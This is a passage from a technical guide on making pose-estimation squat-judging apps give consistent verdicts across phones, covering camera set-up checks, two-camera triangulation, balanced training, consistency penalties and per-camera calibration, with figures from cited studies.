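| Knee angle at the lowest point | 92° | 99° |
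| Highest smoothed probability of "down" | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Verdict, with a threshold of 0.60 | Accept | Reject |

Both phones processed almost the same number of frames, and the first large difference is in the position of the knee, so the developer should examine the picture and the pose estimator before the counting rule. The developer can do this by running B's recording on phone A. If the knee is still misplaced, the picture is the likely cause. If A places it correctly, the cause is probably B's software. The developer can then check whether the misplaced knee explains the rejection by replacing B's knee keypoints with hand-marked ones and rerunning the later stages.

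The visibility score is only a clue, because a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate position. Google's *Pose landmark detection guide for Web* defines the score as the likelihood that the joint is visible in the picture.

If the frames are identical, the keypoint coordinates should match almost exactly. If the cameras are in different places, the coordinates should differ, so the developer has to compare each set with joints marked by hand in the picture it came from. If the keypoints are right in both pictures but the angles differ, the cause is the projection or the angle calculation. If the angles match but the class scores don't, the cause is probably in the other features or the classifier.

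Qiu and colleagues apply the same method inside the neural network. Their software replays an app's data through a reference version and finds the first layer where the difference between the two versions jumps. In an 8-bit MobileNetV2 on a Pixel 4, this was the second layer, which led them to a faulty operation in the phone software. Their basic logging added up to 3 milliseconds per frame. On a phone that already has trouble processing frames in time, this could cause extra dropped frames, so the developer should also check the verdict with logging off.

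### Tests that need new recordings

Placing two phones side by side removes most of the difference in viewpoint. If their lenses are 8 centimetres apart and the person is 2 metres away, their viewing directions still differ by about 2 degrees. For the equally sloping 90-degree knee, that changes the measured angle by less than 0.1 degrees near the side-on view but by about 2 degrees near a 45-degree view. The side-on view is therefore better for this test, and swapping the phones' positions halfway through helps cancel the remaining difference.

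For the exposure test, the developer can place two phones of the same model side by side, one on auto exposure and the other with a fixed exposure time and ISO. Both film the same squat, so a difference in squat depth can't explain different verdicts. Using the same settings on different phone models is less informative, because their apertures and image processing may still differ.

For the lighting test, the developer leaves the phone in place and switches a lamp on or off between sets. Alternating the conditions prevents tiredness from affecting only the dark sets. With auto exposure, the test measures the combined effect of the light and the camera's response to it. Repeating the test with a fixed exposure isolates the effect of the light.

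### Separating position from phone

Exchanging two phones' positions produces four readings. In this invented example, the app accepts a knee angle of 100 degrees or less:

| | Phone A | Phone B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 96° | 98° | 97° |
| Position 2 | 107° | 111° | 109° |
| Average | 101.5° | 104.5° | |

Moving from position 1 to position 2 adds 12 degrees on average (109 − 97), and changing from phone A to phone B adds 3 (104.5 − 101.5). The gap between the phones is 2 degrees in position 1 and 4 in position 2, so each gap is 1 degree from the average of 3. This 1 degree is the *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of the phone depends on the position:

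interaction = ((111 − 107) − (98 − 96)) / 2 = 1

Both phones accept the squat in position 1 and reject it in position 2, so the verdict depends on position. But if the threshold were 97 degrees, phone A would accept the squat in position 1 and phone B would reject it.

The interaction is the least certain of the three figures. With only two phones, the first squat gives A's reading in position 1 and B's in position 2, and the second gives A's in position 2 and B's in position 1. If the second squat was 1 degree deeper, that alone would produce the apparent interaction. The position and phone effects aren't affected, because each compares averages that include both squats. Filming one squat with four phones, one of each model in each position, would avoid the problem.

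Random error can also look like a real effect. If single readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, each of the three effects also has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so a 3-degree difference between phones could easily be chance. Averaging 25 repetitions of the whole test reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 degrees.

### Tests that change two things at once

Moving a phone often changes more than the viewpoint. If a user moves it across the room and now has a window behind them, a changed verdict could come from the new viewpoint, the backlighting or both. The developer can close the curtains and use the same lamp for both positions, or test all four combinations of position and light.

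Filming a screen or a print lets every phone film exactly the same squat, but the picture is flat, so moving the camera round it can't bring the far leg into view or hide a hip behind a raised thigh. Switching on a lamp also affects a glowing screen differently from a person. With prints, Yuan and colleagues found that the size of the print and the camera's zoom can change the result. A replay on a screen can help compare two phones' processing, but the developer has to confirm any result about viewpoint or lighting with a real person.

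## Controlling camera placement and adding a second camera

The cheapest way to reduce disagreement between cameras is to make their recordings more alike. Before it starts judging, an app can check the set-up and ask the user to correct anything that fails. These limits would suit an app that judges squat depth from the side, with the phone at about hip height:

| Check | What the app measures | Example limit |
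|---|---|---|
| Whole body in the picture | Positions of the nose and ankles | Outside the top and bottom tenths |
| Distance | Height of the body in the picture | At least 256 pixels |
| Phone still | Movement between frames | Under 10 pixels, averaged over 15 frames |
| Tilt | The phone's motion sensor | Within 10° of level |
| Body direction | Apparent width of the shoulders | Within 10° of side-on |
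| Keypoint confidence | Scores for the near hip, knee and ankle | At least 0.7 |
| Brightness | The area around the body | Few pixels close to black or white |
| Frame rate | The time of each processed frame | At least 30 per second |

The first limit comes from Bodygram, whose software works from front and side photographs of the body. Bodygram also asks for the body to fill at least 22% of the picture's height. A limit in pixels is safer, because 22% is 422 pixels in a picture 1,920 pixels high but only 106 in one 480 pixels high, well below the 256 that Google recommends.

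If the user enters their height H, the app can estimate the distance as

distance = f × H / h

where h is the body's height in pixels and f is the lens's focal length in pixels. With f at 1,660, someone 1.75 metres tall who fills 1,000 pixels is standing about 2.9 metres away.

The test for a still phone comes from Apple's *Explore the Action & Vision app*, which explains a sample app for a beanbag-throwing game. The app shows the player where the target board should appear on the screen, then compares each frame with the previous one until the picture stops moving. A steady picture is also the start signal, so nobody has to touch the phone and risk knocking it.

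Live feedback makes such corrections easier. *Real-Time Cellist Postural Evaluation With On-Device Computer Vision* (Wang et al., 2026) describes an app that draws boxes around the bow and strings, so players can see whether the software has found them and adjust the camera's distance and angle. A squat app could highlight the near leg in the same way. It should also prompt the user to do one practice squat, because a joint that is visible when someone stands may be hidden when they bend.

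### Checking tilt, direction and confidence

An app can calculate a phone's tilt from its motion sensor, which measures the direction of gravity. For the equally sloping 90-degree knee used earlier, seen from far away, a 10-degree tilt lowers the reading by about 1 degree and a 20-degree tilt by almost 4.

Tilt also determines whether the body fits in the picture. Dadashzadeh and colleagues give the allowed range for a camera at height c, at distance d from a person of height H:

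arctan(c/d) − v/2 < downward tilt < arctan((c − H)/d) + v/2

Here v is the vertical field of view. The left side keeps the feet in the picture and the right side keeps the head in. Suppose a phone with a 60-degree vertical view is 2.5 metres from someone 1.8 metres tall. At a height of 0.9 metres, the phone can tilt up or down by as much as 10 degrees. On the floor, it has to tilt up by 6 to 30 degrees, because a level phone would cut off the head. A chair or low shelf is therefore a better place for the phone than the floor.

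In the same study, raising the cameras from 1.8 to 2.2 metres typically changed the pose estimators' average precision by less than 3.5 points. But all the cameras tilted down by 25 to 30 degrees, so this result doesn't apply to a phone on the floor or on a chair.

The app can estimate body direction from the shoulders. If they appear w₀ wide when the person faces the camera and w wide now, at the same distance, the person has turned away from side-on by

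φ = arcsin(w / w₀)

At 10 degrees from a side view, the shoulders appear at 17% of their full width, which is easy to distinguish from the zero width of an exact side view. But at 10 degrees from a front view, they still appear at 98%, and ordinary keypoint errors would hide the difference. Checking for a front view therefore requires another clue, such as the estimated depth of each shoulder. Jánošová and colleagues believe that three-dimensional pose estimation can guide patients to within 10 degrees of the right position, but they didn't test this.

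One of Bodygram's checks for a side view is whether the eyes are less than 50 pixels apart in a 1080p picture. A fixed pixel limit is a weak test on its own, because someone 1.75 metres tall who fills only 22% of an upright picture would pass it even when looking straight at the camera, with their eyes about 14 pixels apart.

The confidence limit of 0.7 comes from Chen, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation and Error Characterization of a Multi-View 3D Markerless Motion Capture System*. They filmed six adults doing squats and lunges, and compared MediaPipe's joint positions with those from a marker-based system. Errors rose sharply when the visibility score was below 0.5. A limit of 0.7 kept 90.6% of the joint measurements. Raising it to 0.95 kept only 69.8% and reduced the 95th-percentile error only from 114 to 108 millimetres. They used three cameras and could drop a poor view, so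 an app with one camera may need a different limit.

As with exposure, the app should measure brightness around the body instead of across the whole picture. It should measure the frame rate while the pose estimator is running.

### Choosing a view and a tolerance

The best view depends on the criterion, so an app that checks both squat depth and knees that cave inward can have the user film one set from the side and one from the front. It can also use a single compromise view, but this loses some accuracy.

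The developer can set the tolerance from the largest angle error the app can accept. Suppose that is 2 degrees for the equally sloping 90-degree knee. Around the side-on view, the user can turn by about 15 degrees before the error exceeds this limit. Around a 45-degree view, a turn of only about 2 degrees exceeds it, even if the app has corrected for the expected angle. A single tolerance for all views would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

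The app's estimate of body direction can also be wrong. If it can be off by 5 degrees, the app should ask for a correction when the estimate reaches 10 degrees, to keep the true angle within 15. The developer can then test the tolerance by filming squats with phones at several angles around the intended view and checking at which angles the disagreement rate becomes unacceptable.

### What a strict check costs users

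A strict check is hardest to pass in a small room. If the camera has a 60-degree view and a tenth of the picture is left free at the top and bottom, an upright phone at hip height has to be about 2 metres from someone 1.8 metres tall, or about 3.5 metres away if it is turned on its side. *Smartphone Exergames with Real-Time Markerless Motion Capture* (2025) describes this distance as a challenge for its exercise game, because the phone has to capture a standing user's whole body.

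Google states that ML Kit can't detect a pose unless the face is visible, so filming only the legs to save space won't work with it. *Adaptive Framework for Ambient Intelligence in Rehabilitation Assistance* (2025) proposes a system that finds a suitable place automatically. It calculates the space an exercise needs from videos of the patient doing it under a therapist's supervision, accounts for the camera's distance and angle, and looks for a matching area on a map of the room.

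People with limited mobility may fail the check for reasons unrelated to how well they exercise. Someone who holds a chair for balance may hide a knee behind it, and someone who finds walking difficult can't keep returning to the phone to adjust it. Spoken instructions, a choice of left or right side and a limit on practice repetitions would help. If the set-up still fails, it is better to report "unable to judge" than to give a verdict based on a bad recording.

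The main obstacle on older phones is speed. Google reports that its basic pose model runs at about 30 frames per second on a Pixel 3XL, while the more accurate version runs at about 23 on the main processor. Switching to the basic model may let a phone pass the frame-rate check, but then different phones run different models. The app could also ask the user to hold the bottom position for a second, which would give even a phone running at 15 frames per second about 15 frames of it, but not every user can hold a deep squat that long.

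A check that rejects difficult cases will lower the disagreement rate even if no one's recording improves, so the developer should report how many people failed the check alongside the disagreement rate for those who passed. To measure the real improvement, the developer can film the same people before and after they follow the app's instructions.

### How two cameras locate a joint

A single camera cannot measure depth directly, even after a perfect set-up check, but two cameras can do so by *triangulation*, which has three stages.

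The first is calibration, which measures how each lens projects the scene and where the cameras are relative to each other. Chen and colleagues filmed a printed checkerboard in several positions, then used software to estimate the camera settings and positions that best explained where its corners appeared. The remaining calibration error was below 3 millimetres, compared with a typical joint error of 45 millimetres, so better calibration would have helped little. But moving either camera invalidates the calibration of their relative positions.

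The cameras then have to be synchronised. Jánošová and colleagues placed a tablet showing a millisecond timer in view of all their phones. Dadashzadeh and colleagues used a clap to align their cameras with the motion-capture system, with the moment when the wrists were closest together as the reference point. Chen and colleagues estimate that a delay of one frame (33 milliseconds) would shift a joint by 2 millimetres at typical speeds, but by 13 to 24 millimetres during fast movements. Halfway down the two-second squat described earlier, the hips would move about 26 millimetres in one frame, but at the lowest point they would hardly move.

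In the final stage, the software draws a ray from each camera through the knee's position in that camera's image. The knee should be where the two rays cross. Small keypoint errors usually make the rays miss each other, so the software chooses the point that fits both best. After doing the same for the hip and ankle, it can calculate the knee angle in three dimensions. A large gap between two rays suggests that a keypoint is wrong, but it doesn't show which camera's image contains the error.

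The accuracy depends on the angle between the cameras. Suppose each camera's keypoint errors shift its ray sideways by a standard deviation of σ at the person's distance, and the errors are independent. If the cameras' viewing directions differ by an angle α, the standard deviation in the least certain horizontal direction is

σ / √(1 − |cos α|)

This equals σ at 90 degrees, 1.4σ at 60 and 2.7σ at 30. It rises back to 2.7σ at 150 degrees, because cameras that nearly face each other have rays that almost overlap, just as cameras close together do.

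Chen and colleagues' results fit the first half of this pattern. On the same measurements, cameras 75 degrees apart had a root mean square joint error of 62 millimetres, compared with about 73 for pairs 37.5 degrees apart. A third camera reduced the error only to 59, but it helped more with hidden joints. The system could locate 91% of joints with three cameras and 81% with the 75-degree pair. In *Evaluating the accuracy of table tennis 3D markerless motion capture*, moving two cameras from 100 to 145 centimetres apart also brought their elbow measurements closer to the reference in all three phases of the stroke.

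### All 28 pairs from eight cameras

*Influence of camera geometry on 3D joint angle estimation* (Zhao, Zhang and Graham, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of camera pairs. Eight cameras filmed 23 female soccer players doing squats, jumps, hops and the Y-balance test, in which a person stands on one leg and reaches out with the other. The researchers calculated joint angles from every possible pair of cameras and compared them with the angles from a system that used all eight.

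The table gives typical root mean square differences in degrees, averaged here over the right and left legs. "Same quarter" means both cameras were in the same quarter of the room, such as the front left. "Diagonal" means they were in opposite quarters.

| Camera pair | Angle between cameras | Hip bend | Hip, sideways | Hip rotation | Knee bend | Ankle bend | Ankle, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
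| Same quarter | 28° | 11.2 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 14.2 |
| Both in front | 69° | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Both behind | 81° | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Both on the right | 95° | 4.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Both on the left | 116° | 5.5 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Diagonal | 161° | 8.4 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

Pairs with a moderate separation did best on every joint angle, as the geometry predicts. But the formula also predicts that diagonal pairs will do worst, and they did so only for sideways movement and rotation of the hip. This may be because two cameras in the same quarter miss the same joints, while cameras on opposite sides can each capture joints the other misses.

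The study can't show how camera height affects any of these angles, because the groups' average heights were all between 2.2 and 2.6 metres. Zhao and colleagues cite a jumping experiment in which cameras at 3 metres and 1.4 metres had similar errors. The hip-bend figures also need caution, because elsewhere the paper reports a constant offset in this angle, with errors of 17 to 28 degrees, which the group figures don't reflect.

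A more basic limitation is that the eight-camera reference was also markerless and used the same videos and calibration as the pairs. Both systems could therefore make the same mistakes, and the true errors could be greater than these figures. Chen and colleagues' marker-based comparison independently supports avoiding narrow separations, but not the exact number of degrees.

Camera position still matters with two cameras. During squats, knee angles typically differed by about 6 degrees between camera pairs, enough to reverse many verdicts near a threshold. The two-camera system also failed to produce usable results for about 6% of squat trials and 22% of Y-balance trials. Most of the Y-balance failures occurred because one leg crossed in front of the other.

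Triangulation is also not always more accurate than a good single-camera method. Chen and colleagues' three-camera system had an average angle error of 6.4 degrees, while the single-phone body models described earlier had knee errors of 4.3 to 5.3 degrees, although the people, movements and angles differed.

A depth camera is an alternative to a second phone, but accuracy varies widely between models. In Dadashzadeh and colleagues' tests with one pose estimator, the average joint error was 104 millimetres with a Femto Bolt, 134 with a RealSense and 345 with a ZED 2.

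### Using the better view for each measurement

A simpler way to use two cameras is to skip three-dimensional reconstruction and measure each feature in only one camera's picture. The developer decides in advance which camera shows each feature better. For a squat, the app could measure depth from the side and check from the front whether the knees cave inward. This method needs no calibration, but the recordings still have to be synchronised if the app compares the two views moment by moment.

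Jánošová and colleagues tested this method with two phones at right angles to each other. They compared its separability, their measure of how well faulty repetitions stand out from correct ones, with that of one well-placed camera:

| Exercise | One camera | Better of two views | Triangulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the arm sideways | 0.66 | 0.66 (no gain) | 0.67 (+1.5%) |
| Moving the arm backwards | 0.60 | 0.76 (+26.6%) | 0.74 (+23.3%) |
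| Squat | 0.55 | 0.62 (+12.7%) | 0.54 (−1.8%) |

The percentages are relative gains in separability, not reductions in wrong verdicts, and they use MediaPipe's two-dimensional output with one camera as the baseline. Other single-camera baselines would give smaller gains. YOLO26 scored 0.60 on squats with one camera, which would reduce the gain from a second camera to about 3%. MediaPipe's three-dimensional output scored 0.65 for moving the arm backwards with one camera, which would reduce the gain to 17%. The two-camera scores are also the best of seven positions, chosen on the same recordings.

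The second camera helped more clearly when the placement was poor. For squats, MediaPipe's two-dimensional scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 with one camera, depending on its position, and from 0.53 to 0.62 with two. For raising the arm sideways, they ranged from 0.36 to 0.66 with one camera and from 0.58 to 0.66 with two. When one camera has a bad view of a feature, the other is likely to have a good one. For an app whose users put their phones in different places, this consistency may matter more than a higher best score.

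More elaborate ways of combining the views did less well. One method estimated a three-dimensional skeleton from each camera and averaged the two, giving more weight to joints with higher visibility scores. This often failed because MediaPipe gave high scores to joints with poor depth estimates. Another method used RUMPL, a neural network trained to combine views. For all three exercises, it scored lower at every position than one well-placed camera. The researchers suggest that RUMPL needs more than two cameras. They also calculated the calibration for triangulation from the phones' planned positions instead of measuring it, so a proper calibration might improve the triangulation results.

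Jánošová and colleagues still recommend a single camera for rehabilitation exercises, because two phones need more space and are hard to synchronise at home. The case for a second camera is stronger in a clinic, where staff can fix both cameras to the wall, use the same model for each and calibrate them once for many patients.

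## Training and calibrating the model for many cameras

Even users who pass every set-up check will have different phones and film from slightly different places. A developer can train the model to handle those differences, then calibrate individual cameras to correct for some of the differences that remain.

### When a model learns the camera

Suppose a trainer films 500 correct squats on an iPhone and volunteers film 500 faulty ones on a Samsung phone. A neural network can label all 1,000 videos correctly just by recognising the phone. A network that did this would accept any squat filmed on an iPhone.

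Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, demonstrated this with 3,090 photographs of the undersides of shampoo bottles. The networks had to tell two manufacturers apart by tiny differences in the printed batch code. Four people photographed both manufacturers' bottles with five phones in the same room. The researchers then trained each network on three selections of these pictures and tested it on all five phones:

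| Training pictures | ResNet34 | InceptionV3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both manufacturers on all five phones | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Both manufacturers on the same two phones | 95.7% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Each manufacturer on two phones of its own | 50.5% | 51.8% | 55.6% |

When each manufacturer's bottles were photographed with a separate set of phones, ResNet34 learned to identify the manufacturer from the phone, regardless of the bottle. On the fifth phone, which was not in that selection, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In separate tests, the network learned to recognise phones faster than manufacturers, which may explain why it relied on the phone.

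In the middle row, networks trained on images from only two phones also did well on images from the three phones left out of training, which is encouraging. Balance mattered more than the number of phones. But the images were close-up stills of one kind of object under controlled lighting, so two phones may not be enough for videos filmed at home.

The networks probably recognised the phones by fine detail left by image processing. When Jackson and colleagues reduced the pictures to black-and-white masks, the networks could no longer identify the phones, but they could no longer identify the manufacturers either. A posture classifier can discard those traces with less loss by using only keypoints, which keep most of the information it needs. But it can still learn to rely on the viewpoint. If all the faulty squats in its training data come from a frontal camera, it may treat a frontal skeleton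 as a sign of a fault.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* tested 47 general-purpose image models and found that their features contained some information about the camera, even with the central 95% of each picture covered. These traces were strongest in models trained to match pictures with captions. Training one of those models with heavily altered pictures weakened the traces.

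The best remedy is to film correct and faulty squats on every phone and from every viewpoint. If the combinations exist but are uneven, the developer can give each video a weight during training:

weight = (videos with this label × videos from this phone) / (all videos × videos with both)

Suppose phone A filmed 400 correct and 100 faulty squats, and phone B filmed 100 correct and 400 faulty ones. A model that used only the phone to predict the label would be right 80% of the time. The formula gives each video a weight of 0.625 if its combination of phone and label is common and 2.5 if it is rare. Each combination then counts as 250 videos, and the phone no longer predicts the label. If phone A filmed no faulty squats at all, weighting can't help, and the developer has to film some with that phone.

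To check for the shortcut, the developer can leave one phone out of training and test the model on correct and faulty squats from that phone. The test should also use new people, because otherwise the model might do well by recognising someone's clothes or living room.

### Training for consistency

Balanced data removes the advantage of recognising the camera, but it doesn't directly reward the model for giving the same answer to the same squat. *Consistency training* does. It shows the model two versions of one scene, x and x′, and adds a penalty when the outputs differ. Cidon and colleagues used this formula:

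L = L₀(x) + α × Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Lₛ is the penalty for disagreement, and α sets its weight. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total, L.

The researchers tried two penalties. One was *relative entropy*, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to each label k:

Lₛ = Σ P(k | x) × log( P(k | x) / P(k | x′) )

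If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.9 on one phone's video and 0.8 on the other's, the penalty is about 0.04. If the second probability drops to 0.4, the penalty rises to 0.55. The other penalty was *embedding distance*, the distance between the internal features the network computes for the two versions just before its final layer.

To test these penalties, they fine-tuned MobileNetV2 (trained it further) on photographs of objects taken with the Samsung phone. They then measured instability between the Samsung phone and the iPhone:

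| Second version of each Samsung photograph | Instability, embedding distance | Instability, relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 7.2% | 6.6% |
| The iPhone's photograph of the same picture | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| One of ten iPhone photographs from the same class | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Artificial changes in colour, brightness and compression | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 4.8% |

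The two baselines differ because the embedding version has an extra layer. Training on paired photographs reduced instability by 46% relative to its own baseline, and using only ten iPhone photographs per class reduced it by 42%. Needing so few photographs helps because developers can't photograph everything again with every new phone. Artificially altering existing photographs requires no new ones, and with relative entropy it reduced instability by 32%.

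The paper's headline figure is a reduction in instability of about 75%, with no stated baseline. The baseline can't be plain fine-tuning, because the 3.9% reached with the penalty is only 46% below plain fine-tuning's 7.2%. A baseline of about 15.6% would fit, and it lies within the 14% to 17% measured before fine-tuning. However, that range covers five phones, while the 3.9% covers two. For an average pair, instability was about 6% to 10%, as calculated earlier. If the five-phone figure was the baseline, much of the 75% comes from comparing fewer phones. The 46% is a fairer estimate of what the penalty adds.

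Cidon and colleagues also tested two remedies that need no retraining. Converting raw files with the same software gave only the 11.5% improvement mentioned earlier, and only two of the five phones could save raw files. Counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30%. This could help a photo search, but it is meaningless for a classifier that can only accept or reject.

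A larger experiment with robots separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of varied data. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained a model that controls a robot arm from a camera picture. They rendered the same simulated scenes from a normal camera and a displaced one, which gave them 338,575 matching pairs. These are the model's success rates:

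| Training | Normal camera | Displaced cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Normal camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Paired views, no penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with the penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched scenes | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied views, and the penalty added another 7.4 points. In the last row, where the pairs were wrong, the model still learned the correct action for every picture, but the penalty pushed it to act alike in unrelated scenes.

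Small timing errors may do less harm. In *MVP-LAM* (2026), another robot-learning method, training still worked well when one camera's pictures were up to four frames late. But at 30 frames per second, four frames take 0.13 seconds, long enough to pair the bottom of a quick squat with the start of the rise, so a developer should synchronise squat videos before pairing them.

### Learning across viewpoints

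The same approach can teach a model to recognise a posture from different directions. *Foundation Model for Skeleton-Based Human Action Understanding* (2025) describes a model that learns from human skeleton data, using recordings of the same action from different cameras as matching pairs. Training also alters each recording differently, so the model has to ignore those changes as well as the viewpoint.

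In *MVP-LAM*, adding camera viewpoints improved the model's internal description of the action more than adding data or enlarging the model. If this holds for exercise, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to film 100 squats with four cameras than 400 squats with one. Those 100 squats would still need to come from many people, because extra cameras don't add new bodies or new ways of squatting.

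A developer can also generate viewpoints artificially. *Learning View-Disentangled Human Pose Representation by Contrastive Cross-View Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) describes a method that rotates three-dimensional poses to random angles and projects them into two dimensions. One motion-capture recording of a squat can then provide training examples from any direction. These projections have no hidden joints or misplaced keypoints, so they are cleaner than data from a real phone. The method mixes them in equal numbers with keypoints detected in real pictures, so the training data still includes some of those errors.

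In *View-Invariant Probabilistic Embedding for Human Pose*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained a network to turn two-dimensional keypoints into a short list of numbers that stays similar when the camera moves. Because different postures can produce the same two-dimensional keypoints, the network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single point. It was better at finding similar poses from other viewpoints than methods that first estimate a three-dimensional skeleton. This doesn't show that the method would suit a check of squat depth, because distinguishing a knee angle of 88 degrees from one of 93 is much harder than finding a similar pose.

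Three-dimensional joint angles still depend partly on the viewpoint, because errors in estimated depth vary with the camera's position. Developers should therefore test three-dimensional systems from several viewpoints too.

### When consistency hides a fault

A penalty on disagreement between cameras would, on its own, favor a model that accepts every squat, because its verdicts would always match. The ordinary loss discourages this, but the penalty can still train the model to miss a real fault that only one of the cameras can see.

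Suppose a side camera shows clearly whether the knees travel past the toes, a frontal camera doesn't show it at all, and 20% of squats have this fault. The model gives each squat a fault score of s from the side and f from the front. Training minimises the average of

(s − y)² + (f − y)² + λ(s − f)²

where y is 1 for a faulty squat and 0 for a correct one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the side view gives faulty squats a score of 1 and correct ones 0. The frontal view gives every squat 0.2, because it can't do better than the average. With the penalty, the frontal score stays at 0.2, but the side view's score for a faulty squat becomes

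s = (1 + 0.2λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 2, the score is 0.47, so a system that rejects squats scoring above 0.5 now accepts a fault that the side camera shows clearly. The disagreement rate falls from 20% to zero because the system now misses every faulty squat on both cameras.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let the side camera catch the fault again, and correct squats would still fall below it at 0.13. But the gap between the scores of correct and faulty squats has shrunk from 1 to 0.33, so random errors are more likely to reverse the verdict.

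One way to avoid this is to penalise disagreement only where the two outputs should match. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) does this for a robot model that also predicts what its camera will see next. The penalty covers only the outputs that shouldn't depend on the camera, so each view can still predict its own future picture. A squat app could penalise disagreement about squat depth if both cameras show it well enough, but not about whether the knees pass the toes when one camera faces the person.

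After consistency training, the developer should compare the new model's false acceptances with the earlier model's, separately for each fault and each camera. A lower disagreement rate could mean that the model no longer detects a fault.

### Calibrating each camera

Calibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output. The developer films the same squats with the new camera and a reference method, such as marker-based motion capture, then fits a simple correction:

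corrected angle = a + b × measured angle

Here *a* corrects a constant error and *b* corrects one that grows or shrinks with the angle. Using another phone as the reference would make the two phones agree more often, but it would also copy the other phone's errors.

A correction like this removes only the systematic part of a difference. In the earlier example of cameras A and B, a bias of 2 degrees and a standard deviation of 5 degrees gave a predicted disagreement rate of 17%. Removing the bias lowers it only to 16%, because most of the disagreement comes from scatter. If the bias were 10 degrees and the standard deviation 2 degrees, removing the bias would reduce the rate from 40% to about 6%.

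Calibration works best for a constant difference, such as one caused by a lens. It works less well for viewpoint differences, whose error varies from person to person. If the error per squat has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, 25 independent squats are enough to estimate a constant bias with a standard error of 1 degree.

The developer must also keep the squats used for fitting separate from those used for testing, or the correction will look better than it is. When there are too few squats to set some aside, *cross-fitting* lets the developer use all of them for both. The developer divides the squats into five groups, keeping each person's squats together, then corrects each group with a formula fitted to the other four and measures the error on the corrected readings.

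Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, used cross-fitting to calibrate a phone that measures how cloudy water is. They trained a network on pictures from a Samsung Galaxy A52, then photographed 103 of the same water samples with a Huawei P60 Pro in the same lit enclosure. The Huawei readings were about as accurate as the Samsung's in fairly clear water, but far too low in cloudy water. The researchers corrected them with

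log(1 + corrected reading) = a + b × log(1 + original reading)

The correction cut the average error from 6.9 to 3.3 turbidity units, but it made readings worse near 5 units, the threshold for the verdict. The average error rose from 0.4 to 0.7 for samples between 1 and 5 units, and from 0.7 to 2.6 for those between 5 and 10. Among the 52 samples below 10 units, the correction removed both cases in which the phone had missed cloudy water but introduced three false alarms, so the total number of wrong verdicts didn't fall.

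Because a single formula had to raise the readings in very cloudy water, it also raised readings near the threshold that were already about right. Olivares and colleagues had only seven samples between 4 and 6 units, too few to show how the correction performs right at the threshold. Calibrating a squat app on depths from 50 to 150 degrees could likewise make readings near the 90-degree threshold less accurate. The developer should collect most of the calibration squats near that threshold and check the verdicts there, as well as the average error.

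They also found that their software had ignored the pictures' orientation tags, so the network received the Huawei pictures turned 90 degrees compared with the Samsung ones. In a separate comparison, rotating them reduced the average error from 7.0 to 6.5 units. A developer should fix such faults before calibrating, because a correction fitted to rotated pictures will be wrong once someone fixes the rotation.

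Calibration can also adjust the model's internal features. Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, studied models that find pictures of the same person on different security cameras. Such models tend to judge two pictures from the same camera as too similar. For each camera c, the researchers calculated the mean m and standard deviation σ of every feature f, then replaced the feature with

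(f − m_c) / σ_c

This needs no labels or retraining. On pictures of people from the front, back and side, mean average precision (a score for how highly the model ranks the right matches) rose from 68.3 to 76.2. Normalising by both camera and body direction raised it to 80.5.

The method assumes that every camera records a similar mix of people and postures. Suppose a clinic's phone records squats that average 100 degrees and a gym's phone records squats that average 80. Adjusting both cameras' measurements to the same average would make a typical squat at the clinic look as deep as a typical squat at the gym. The developer of a posture system should calculate each camera's average from the same squats filmed by both cameras, so that the adjustment doesn't remove real differences between the people.

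Moving the threshold is simpler still, but a threshold that suits one collection of pictures can fail on another. Von Stryk and Keuper set thresholds for deepfake detectors so that each detector missed the same share of fakes as it wrongly flagged of real pictures. When they used older artificial pictures to set the threshold, one detector, UnivFD, wrongly flagged 0.2% of real phone photographs. When they used newer ones, it flagged 39.1%. The older threshold was no better in practice, because UnivFD then caught almost none of the newer fakes.

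The detector's scores for real and artificial pictures overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them well. The two thresholds differed because they were set on different pictures, not because of the phones, so this is a general warning about how thresholds are set. A threshold tuned on exaggerated faults filmed in a laboratory could work very well there but either miss the subtler faults people make at home or reject many good squats.

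### Do stronger models solve the problem?

A model trained on more pictures might be less affected by which camera took them. Tang (2026) tested this in *From Canon to Nikon* with a model trained on 75,000 photographs of the retina. Tang left the model unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its features, using pictures from a Canon camera. The table shows the classifiers' scores on new pictures from the Canon and from a Nikon, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

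| Condition | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 | 0.690 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |

Changing the camera made no difference for some conditions but left the classifier nearly useless for another. The effect could also vary between exercise faults, so a posture system that reliably detects shallow squats on a new phone might still miss lifted heels.

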